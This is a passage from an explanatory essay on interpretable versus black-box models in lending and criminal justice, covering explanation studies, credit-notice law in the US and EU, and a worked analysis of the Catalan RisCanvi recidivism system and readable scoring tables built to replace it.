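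Readable models may not help people catch mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people online to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. People who saw a simple model's calculation were better at anticipating its predictions. But seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting large errors, possibly because it gave them too much information at once.

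This is a serious problem for a deployer that relies on staff to catch errors case by case. However, the experiment compared a visible calculation with a hidden one and did not test post hoc explanations, so it does not show that an explained black box would do better. Its participants were also not experts. The doctors in the pneumonia case instead read through the whole model before anyone relied on it. A deployer can do the same, then test whether its staff make better decisions with the calculation shown or hidden.

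### Presentable models and easy targets

A dishonest deployer can also choose among equally accurate models to get the explanation it prefers. Thackshanaramana compared two models' explanations for 200 people who received the same income prediction from both. For boosted trees, the main factors were consistently marital status, family relationship and occupation. For logistic regression, they were education, sex and age. A company that wanted to avoid questions about sex discrimination could deploy the trees, even though the family relationships in these records include "husband" and "wife", which reveal a person's sex. *X Hacking* (2024) uses that term for searching through similarly accurate models to find one with a convenient explanation.

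An interpretable model makes discrimination harder to conceal, because anyone can see which features it uses and ask what they stand for. A deployer can still conceal it by picking the interpretable model whose features look most innocent, so an auditor would need to compare outcomes between groups and see a record of the models the deployer considered. Post hoc explanations make concealment easier. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, say these explanations are popular partly because businesses can provide them without disclosing the model. They add that giving people more numerous and varied explanations would eventually reveal the model anyway.

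Disclosure has costs of its own. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that what a decision tree can reveal about its training data grows at most in proportion to its number of end points, so small trees protect privacy. But simple models can be easy to fool. Suppose a lender predicts repayment for anyone with no late payments and default for everyone else. Of 1,000 borrowers, 300 default, and 50 of those have no late payments. If every other defaulter could hide their late payments, the error rate would rise by

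(300 − 50) / 1,000 = 25 percentage points.

Hsu and colleagues prove a similar minimum for all rule lists when an attacker can change one yes-or-no feature per person. This doesn't show that black boxes are safer, and Hsu and colleagues cite other work that found larger neural networks are more vulnerable to attack. Rudin argues that gaming is a sign of a badly designed score, because raising a well-designed score should mean becoming a better borrower. Her argument is reasonable when borrowers raise their scores by paying off debts, but it doesn't address borrowers who lie about their debts, so a lender that publishes its rules should use facts it can verify.

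Hsu and colleagues suggest that a deployer under attack switch to another model in the Rashomon set that relies on different features. On the COMPAS data, a larger and more varied set of trees was more likely to contain one that withstood the attack. However, disclosing more trees let an attacker reconstruct the training data more accurately. Switching would also change some people's decisions for reasons unrelated to them.

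### What the law requires

American lenders may use black boxes, but they must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official commentary on the federal credit rules says these reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. One method in the commentary finds the reasons by comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for writing refusal notices and illustrated it by comparing an applicant with a much stronger one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a comparison with someone close to the pass mark would better show where the application fell short.

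Lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons remains in force after recent deregulation. A 2022 CFPB circular said that lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give such reasons. The agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same duty (*Withdrawn Guidance*), but withdrawing guidance does not repeal the rule it interprets. The April 2026 changes that removed disparate-impact liability did not target the notices either, judging by the three main changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026).

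Enforcement is less certain. In November 2026, the advocacy group Better Markets criticised AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The group said the guidance ignored the risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Customers will be able to check the inputs, but a list of inputs does not show how a model combined them.

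In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

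The judgment supports Rudin's view that an explanation must describe the real procedure, but does not require an interpretable model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) had already proposed telling people what would have changed the decision, and a lender can do that accurately for a black box. A lender with an interpretable model could still break the law if it sent customers a formula they could not understand.

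The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk system, such as one that scores creditworthiness, contributes to a decision that seriously harms someone's interests. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right and for most duties concerning high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties, for systems such as credit scoring, to as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal kept the start date for the right to an explanation but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which would make it unclear when people could use the right.

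Rudin proposes two stricter rules. The first would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. To enforce it, regulators would first have to decide how close the two models' performance must be to count as equal, and the company selling the black box would have little reason to look hard for an interpretable model that matches it. The second would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Courts, hospitals and customers would then know how much accuracy the black box gained them, though the rule would not settle how much accuracy is worth giving up for interpretability.

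## A system worked through: recidivism risk in Catalan prisons

In 2024, auditors advised the Catalan prison service to switch from its system for predicting reoffending to boosted trees. At the time, the service had no comparison of the kind Rudin proposes. Singh and Castillo have since built a readable scoring table for the same task and tested it against both the service's system and boosted trees.

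### How RisCanvi works

Catalan prisons have used a system called RisCanvi ("risk change" in Catalan) since 2009. They held 9,583 people in September 2026 (Castaño, 2026, *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%*). RisCanvi estimates five risks: that a prisoner will harm themselves, be violent in prison, break the terms of the sentence, reoffend after release, or reoffend violently. Staff first fill in a screening form with ten factors. If it shows a high risk, or the original crime was violent, they complete a form with 43 factors, which rates each risk as low, medium or high.

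For three of the five risks, the formula is a scoring table with points that experts chose in 2010. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) gives the short version of the table for violence in prison. A convicted prisoner starts at −3 points. A history of violence, bad conduct in prison and a drug or alcohol problem add three points each, and a lack of money adds two. The cut-off for high risk is five points, so a convicted prisoner with only a violent past and a lack of money scores two and counts as low-risk. The formulas for the other two risks, including general reoffending, are logistic regressions with weights from 2017.

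These formulas were simple enough for anyone to follow, but RisCanvi was a black box to prisoners because the code was not public when Dribia examined it and the software had no technical documentation. *Automating (In)Justice*, an outside audit that Eticas carried out without the government's cooperation, reported that prisoners did not know their own risk rating and that many professionals did not fully understand how the system produced it.

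The ratings inform decisions about short leave, transfers and parole. About 11 years after RisCanvi's launch, some 750 staff worked with it every day, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Around 100 of them were validators, who could change the rating. An official said the validators' decision matched the algorithm's in at least 95% of cases. The validators may have followed the algorithm or reached the same view without it. Only an experiment that varied the score, like the one in college admissions, could distinguish these explanations.

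### What the auditors found

Eticas compared RisCanvi's risk factors with public data on about 3,600 people released in 2015 and judged the system unreliable. RisCanvi's designer, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, replied that the algorithm had changed substantially since then (Desmarais, 2024, *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*).

Dribia Data Research had access to the government's records and could rerun the current formulas. The long form gave a high rating for general reoffending to only 6.4% of people who did not reoffend, but it missed 81.3% of those who did. Dribia explained that whoever set the cut-offs had prioritized avoiding false alarms. Dribia found no serious bias against women, foreigners or people under 30 on the long form. For general reoffending, the false positive rate for foreigners was 56% of the rate for Spaniards.

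Dribia then trained CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, on all 43 factors. The AUC for general reoffending rose from 0.62 to 0.69. Dribia recommended a modern model such as CatBoost, with SHAP explanations for staff, or at least a review of the cut-offs.

This comparison is weak evidence on whether the prisons need a black box. CatBoost was trained on people released in the same year as those in the test, while RisCanvi's weights came from older work. A newly fitted scoring table would have had the same advantage. *Enhancing a Recidivism Prediction Tool With Machine Learning* (Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo, 2021) had also found that fitted models outperformed the hand-made formula. The AUCs are also imprecise, because the test set is a fifth of the 2,251 available assessments, or only about 450 people.

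### Fitting a readable table

Singh and Castillo first needed reliable labels. Someone may return to prison for a crime committed before their previous sentence, so a return does not prove that they reoffended. The Department of Justice counts people as reoffenders only if they return for a crime committed within five years of release. Its staff had applied this rule by hand, which was slow. The researchers wrote a program to apply the rule and corrected it until it reproduced every official label for 2010–2015. They could then label 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data.

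The test data were the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended. The training data were all 8,177 releases from 2010–2014, plus 1,958 people released in 2015–2018 who had reoffended before 2019. The researchers left out everyone else released in 2015–2018, because nobody could have known by 2019 whether they would avoid reoffending for five years.

The new scoring table gives whole-number points for the 43 factors. Each factor runs from favourable to adverse, and no factor can have negative points. A prisoner who overcomes a drug problem therefore cannot get a higher score as a result. A solver looked for the table with the highest balanced accuracy, which gives reoffenders and non-reoffenders equal weight:

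balanced accuracy = 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate) / 2.

The researchers ran the solver for four hours from each of ten random seeds. It never proved that it had found the best possible table, so "best" here means the best it found.

A second search, for fairer models, minimised the largest gap in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality, while allowing balanced accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point. Combining the results from all ten seeds gave 78 competing models. The last row of the table below combines their scores using a method explained later.

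| Test results, 2019 releases | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 70.7% | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% |
| Single scoring table | 70.0% | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 70.6% | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

*The middle two rows are averages over ten random seeds.*

RisCanvi has the highest ordinary accuracy, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 71% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is poor partly because of its cut-offs. In Dribia's data, counting a medium rating as a prediction of reoffending would raise RisCanvi's balanced accuracy from about 56% to 60%. The new models' balanced accuracy is still much higher, so they probably separate reoffenders from others better.

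The boosted trees beat the scoring table by 0.7 points, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 1,881 people. The researchers conclude that the case for replacing RisCanvi with something as complex as CatBoost is weak, and their results support this. But either replacement, used at these cut-offs, would wrongly flag more than 40% of the people who would not reoffend, compared with about 5% now. A prison service that adopted the more accurate model without reconsidering its cut-off would treat many prisoners much more harshly.

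The evidence on fairness is less clear. Before any search for fairer tables, the single table's false positive rates differed between groups by up to 30.1 points on the training data but only 2.5 on the test data. Some groups were also small. Women made up less than 4% of releases, so the test data probably included only about 70 of them, too few to measure a gap of a few points.

### How much the 78 tables disagree

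On average, two of the 78 tables picked at random agree on 91% of people in the test data. If the tables have about the same error rate as the single table, the worst-case formula gives 54% agreement. Actual agreement is much higher because the tables mostly make the same mistakes. All 78 agree on nearly 70% of people, and most of the other 30% or so are close to the cut-off.

The tables make similar predictions but use very different points, so the prison's choice of table could still change the reasons it gives a prisoner for a high rating.

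Singh and Castillo contrast their result with the severe disagreement that others found in the COMPAS data, but their 91% figure is an average. Marx and colleagues reported an ambiguity of 44% in their COMPAS study. The closest equivalent in the Catalan data is the 30% of people who received any conflicting prediction.

Even those two figures are not comparable, because the 44% comes from a separate search for each person, while the Catalan figure comes from a pool of models, which can miss many conflicts. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established whether some qualifying table could reverse a given person's prediction.

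The requirements beyond accuracy may also have reduced disagreement. Every Catalan table had to have non-negative points and small gaps between groups, which rules out some tables that would have conflicted with the rest. A fair test of this would run the same search on the same records with and without those requirements.

### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

To settle the remaining conflicts, the researchers propose a lowest-risk policy. The prison calculates a prisoner's score on all 78 tables and uses the lowest:

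score(*x*) = min over *f* in the pool of *f*(*x*).

If 77 tables put a prisoner above the cut-off and one puts them below it, the policy predicts that they will not reoffend. The policy still guarantees that a prisoner's progress cannot raise their score, because an improvement that cannot raise the score on any table cannot raise the lowest score. Each rating also comes from a single readable table, which would not be true of a vote.

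Of the 1,881 people in the test data, about 545 reoffended and 1,336 did not. Compared with the single table, the policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 77 more reoffenders. The exchange is worthwhile only if missing a reoffender is less than about 2.6 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Many people would accept the exchange if the new offence were a minor theft, but many would not if it were a serious assault, and the label does not distinguish between the two.

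The policy had higher balanced accuracy than voting, picking a table at random for each person, or using the highest score. Because the policy becomes more lenient as the pool grows, the prison service would have to fix the tolerance and the search procedure in advance. Otherwise it could change how many people it flagged just by running the solver for longer.

### Whether doubt should favour the prisoner

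The legal argument rests on *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should benefit the accused. Spanish prison law requires a final report before release that includes a "probability judgment" about the prisoner's future behaviour. Singh and Castillo argue that the law therefore treats the assessment as uncertain, so the principle should apply to it. They add that prisoners usually cannot see the scoring rule, so they cannot show that an equally good one would have favoured them. When such a rule exists, the policy gives them the favourable result without an appeal.

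*Favor rei* usually applies to doubt about whether someone committed a crime. These prisoners have already been convicted, and the doubt is now about whether they will reoffend, so a court might reasonably give more weight to future victims than it would at a trial. But the argument about appeals does not depend on *favor rei*. If the prison has no reason to prefer one table and the prisoner cannot find the others, it seems fair that the prison should bear the burden of the choice.

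The policy also addresses only a small part of the doubt about whether a prisoner will reoffend. It flags people only if all 78 tables predict that they will, yet about half of the people it flagged in the test data did not. If that doubt should favour the prisoner, a unanimous prediction from these tables is not enough to justify keeping someone in prison.

Another objection is that the policy applies different tables to different people, so two prisoners with the same faults to overcome could get credit for different ones. Retraining makes this worse, because a new pool might give no points for a factor that a prisoner had spent months improving.

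The argument applies only where a high score hurts the prisoner. RisCanvi also helps staff plan rehabilitation and estimates the risk of self-harm. Using the lowest self-harm score could leave a prisoner without protection, so the same concern for the prisoner would favour a higher one.

How staff and courts use the scores also matters. The researchers cite reports that prosecutors have opposed parole by quoting a high RisCanvi score that the prison's own team had lowered and explained why. They say that any new model or policy should be tested with the people who would use it.

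### Whether the training data flatter the policy

The lowest-risk policy had a balanced accuracy of 73.6% on the training data, below the single table's 75.8%, but on the test data its balanced accuracy was slightly higher than the table's. The missing non-reoffenders may explain the reversal. Everyone in the training data who left prison in 2015–2018 had reoffended, so any characteristic that became more common in those years could look like a sign of risk. Tables fitted to such data would tend to overestimate the risk of people released later.

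The errors fit this explanation. From the training data to the test data, the single table's false positive rate rose from 26.1% to 43.0%, while its false negative rate fell from 22.4% to 17.0%. If the scores were generally too high, any policy that lowered them would help, even one unrelated to disagreement between models.

Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the missing non-reoffenders are one reason for the policy's success. They argue that every deployer faces the same gap, since it always takes five years to confirm that someone has not reoffended. Deployers do have to wait for those labels, but they can choose whether to include recent reoffenders without non-reoffenders from the same years. Singh and Castillo found that training on the complete years alone lowered accuracy, but they do not report how the lowest-risk policy performed in that case.

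They also do not compare the policy with a single table that has a higher cut-off, which would also reduce false positives and increase false negatives. If that did equally well, the prison could be just as lenient while judging everyone by the same table. People released in 2020 have now passed the five-year mark, so the Department could label their outcomes and run this comparison on cases that were not used to build the tables.
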